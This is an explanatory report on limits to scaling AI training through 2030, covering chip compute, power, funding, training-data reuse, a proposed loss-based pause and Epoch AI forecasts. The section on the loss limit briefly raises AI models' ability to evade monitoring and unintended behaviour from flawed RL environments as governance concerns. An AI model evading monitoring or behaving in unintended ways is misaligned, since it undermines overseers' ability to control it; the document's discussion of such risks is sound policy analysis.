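The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. It grew faster in 2023, about sixfold, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Supplies of Google's own chips have recently grown much faster. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much computing power as in the second.

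These figures cover new chips. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity in use has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow towards that rate. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so the largest run uses a growing share of the world's chips.

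A rough calculation shows how long this could continue. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. All the world's AI chips could have done about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in three months at the speed Microsoft's chips reached on MAI-Base-2. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1.6 per cent of that. The table assumes that the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year.

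| Year | Share of world capacity, if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | Share, if capacity grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2027 | 7% | 4% |
| 2028 | 13% | 6% |
| 2030 | 53% | 13% |

According to Epoch AI, five large cloud companies owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, an average of 14 per cent each. The largest training run would therefore need nearly all the chips owned by an average company in this group by 2028 if capacity grows slowly, or by 2030 if it grows quickly. No company could stop serving customers and running experiments for three months, so growth in training compute would have to slow a year or two earlier. These dates start from an estimate of Grok 4's training compute that is speculative and far above the one for GPT-5. Starting from GPT-5 would make them three to five years later.

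A training run is easiest to manage at a single site. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX's Colossus 2 reached the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in mid-2026, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Capacity would then be doubling only every ten months, slower than the trend, unless another site overtakes Hyperion. At the efficiency of the MAI-Base-2 run, Hyperion could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months.

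Demand from customers could limit scaling because serving models uses the same chips as training them. A developer that can sell every token it produces gives up revenue whenever it assigns chips to a larger training run. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are.

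### Electric power

Epoch AI and EPRI, a US electricity research institute, forecast that training one leading model could require more than 4 gigawatts by 2030, Modern Power Systems reported. Training runs at the time used 100 to 150 megawatts, according to Latitude Media, and the largest runs' peak power demand had been growing 2.2-fold a year. The two organizations also forecast that total US AI power capacity would rise from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50.

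The largest sites are growing fast enough to supply such a run. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, already has about 1.1 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a site with more than 4 gigawatts would open around the end of 2027. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt. The two trends imply that computation per watt has improved by about 40 per cent a year.

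Finding power for everything else may be harder. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and serving users each took about a third of AI's power. Developers can serve users from many sites, and they can split a training run between sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. But they still need enough generating capacity in total, and American data centres have already contributed to a backlog of orders for gas turbines. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's view that companies can probably get the chips and capital they need but may run short of power by 2030.

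### Money

Funding for further scaling is already harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the group as a whole would have to borrow, sell shares or use its savings to keep building at the same pace. Growth would then depend on what investors and lenders expect AI to earn, though funding wouldn't set a fixed limit.

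Anthropic's compute spending shows how soon current growth rates become implausible. The company was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. Two more years of fourfold growth would bring it to about $640 billion a year in late 2028. Anthropic's existing commitments average about $116 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030. Unless it signs more contracts, its spending will fall below the fourfold trend in 2027.

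### Text

Training data could limit scaling because the supply of human-written text grows far more slowly than computing capacity. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) projected that developers would be training on the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

The date depends on how a developer divides its compute between parameters and tokens. At Microsoft's ratio of 625 tokens per active parameter, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 320 trillion tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20, it would need only 58 trillion, but the model would have 2.9 trillion active parameters instead of about 500 billion. A shortage of text therefore gives developers a reason to build larger models, even though these cost more to serve.

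Developers can also train on the same text more than once or have another model paraphrase it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much such reused text is worth. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens and up to 120 billion reused ones. Their Compute-Data scaling law changes only the last term of the Chinchilla formula:

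L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η × D′)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens, and D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. The factor η (eta) is the value of a reused token as a fraction of a fresh token's value. At η = 1, the model learns as much from rereading a page as from reading a new one, and at η = 0 it learns nothing from rereading.

The value of η falls as reuse increases. If r is the number of extra passes through the text, then:

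η = (R/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R))

However many times a model reads the text, the repeats together are worth at most R times the original. Qin and colleagues found that R falls as models grow and as the amount of fresh text per parameter rises. A likely reason is that a larger model learns more from a page the first time and has less to gain from seeing it again.

The table applies their fitted values for repetition to models with 20 fresh tokens per parameter. Only the first row is within the range of sizes they tested.

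| Parameters | Value of a second pass, relative to fresh text | Most that repeats can add, as a multiple of the original text |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 0.88 | 4.0 |
| 3 billion | 0.79 | 2.1 |
| 7 billion | 0.72 | 1.5 |
| 70 billion | 0.47 | 0.6 |

A common rule of thumb is to train on the same data up to four times. This law implies that the rule suits only models of about 3 billion parameters trained near the Chinchilla ratio. The recommended number of passes is lower for larger models and for models trained on more text per parameter. An earlier law for repeated data used the same ceiling for every model and fitted the experiments less well.

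Paraphrasing works better than repetition for the smallest models, but the law predicts that it is ineffective for models with 7 billion or more parameters. That prediction may not hold for the leading developers. Qin and colleagues used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters to write the paraphrases, and a much stronger model might add explanations and connections that a large model could learn from. They also cite a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues in which a mix with about 30 per cent rephrased text made training 5 to 10 times faster.

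The law distinguishes three kinds of training run. In a compute-bound run, more passes over the existing text would still lower the loss. In a data-bound run, extra passes would lower it little, and the developer needs fresh text. In a model-bound run, even unlimited fresh text would hardly help, and the developer needs more parameters. If the extrapolation is roughly right, frontier developers can't make up for a shortage of text just by using more chips to train on the same text again.

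### A common limit on loss

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would stop at an agreed limit, based on loss and other measurements, even if they had the resources to go further. They would commit not to cross it until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Sam Altman supported the idea and connected it to the White House Accords, under which laboratories had agreed to establish safety standards, according to Mowshowitz.

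Developers can forecast loss from smaller models, so they would know before starting a training run whether the result was likely to cross a limit on loss. A limit on training compute would be easier to state, but better algorithms would let developers keep building stronger models without exceeding it. A limit on loss would cover those improvements too.

Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures but raised three objections to relying on loss, summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The first is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A tightening limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

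Kaplan's second objection is that companies could inflate their measured loss with almost no downside. Larsen and colleagues, at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, share this concern. They suggest that technical auditors could read a company's training code and data, then train the model a little further to bring out any abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would be hard to judge. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, and the model might then do worse on a test of predicting one.

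The third objection is that the limit could make AI more dangerous. Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments (the tasks and simulated settings in which its models train), and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories could use the wait to find better ways to train.

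Kaplan would therefore track, alongside loss, the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking overall capability would close the gap that o3 exposes. All three measures are harder to forecast before a training run than loss is, so they work better as additions to a loss limit than as replacements for it.

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They concluded that it would help, but less than other ways of slowing AI down. Ivanov calculates that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if results from open-weight models apply to closed ones. Larsen and colleagues also think existing base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build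 more capable systems despite the cap.

Their greatest concern is an "overhang" of unused algorithmic progress. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the pause, and a company could apply them all at once if the limit were relaxed or if it broke its promise. The methods could also be stolen by, or leaked to, a competitor that had not agreed to the limit. If better methods and extra chips each multiplied the available effective compute by 2.5 during a one-year cap, the first run afterwards could use about six times as much. By Microsoft's scaling law, the loss above the floor would then fall by 28 per cent in one step. OpenAI's rapid improvement in 2026 may be an example, if gw is right that the company had two years of unused ideas.

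Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every method of slowing AI creates an overhang, and that a pause can still do good if the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm of faster progress afterwards. Lifting the limit gradually would reduce the jump. They would favour the proposal much more strongly if it restricted research on pretraining algorithms as well as large runs, and they want a neutral third party to judge compliance.

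### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that the January run can use whatever Anthropic's researchers discover during the delay. Other companies also remain free to train. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix weaknesses that would be harder to fix once the new model exists.

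### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI has published a forecast of how many notable models will exceed given levels of training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates past trends in spending, chip prices, the length of training runs and the number of models released. It gives three scenarios for models above 10^26 FLOP:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models by the start of 2027 | Models by 2030 |
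|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

In Epoch AI's median scenario, training compute for the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030, with investment roughly tripling each year, and growth then slows as power and chips run short. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building, find the results disappointing and stop increasing their investment. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and put in money before it does. Epoch AI's first versions of the two higher scenarios implied an unreasonably large demand for power in 2030, so it lowered its assumptions about investment.

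The forecast dates from May 2025, and the count for the start of 2027 now looks more likely to be below 30 than above it. MAI-Base-2 and most of the 2026 Claude models fell below the threshold. However, the count includes only publicly known models and treats all models built on one base as a single model.

If training compute grows 4.6-fold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run would use about 5 × 10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030. A single data-centre site seems unlikely to support that. If the largest site keeps doubling its capacity every seven months, a three-month run there in January 2030 could reach about 10^29 FLOP at the efficiency of the MAI-Base-2 run. If it doubles only every ten months, as current building plans suggest, the run could reach about 3 × 10^28. Developers could go further by linking sites, training for longer or using their chips more efficiently. Even the lowest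 of these figures is more than 50 times Grok 4's training compute. Under Microsoft's scaling law, that is enough to halve the gap between the loss and its floor, provided there is enough training text.
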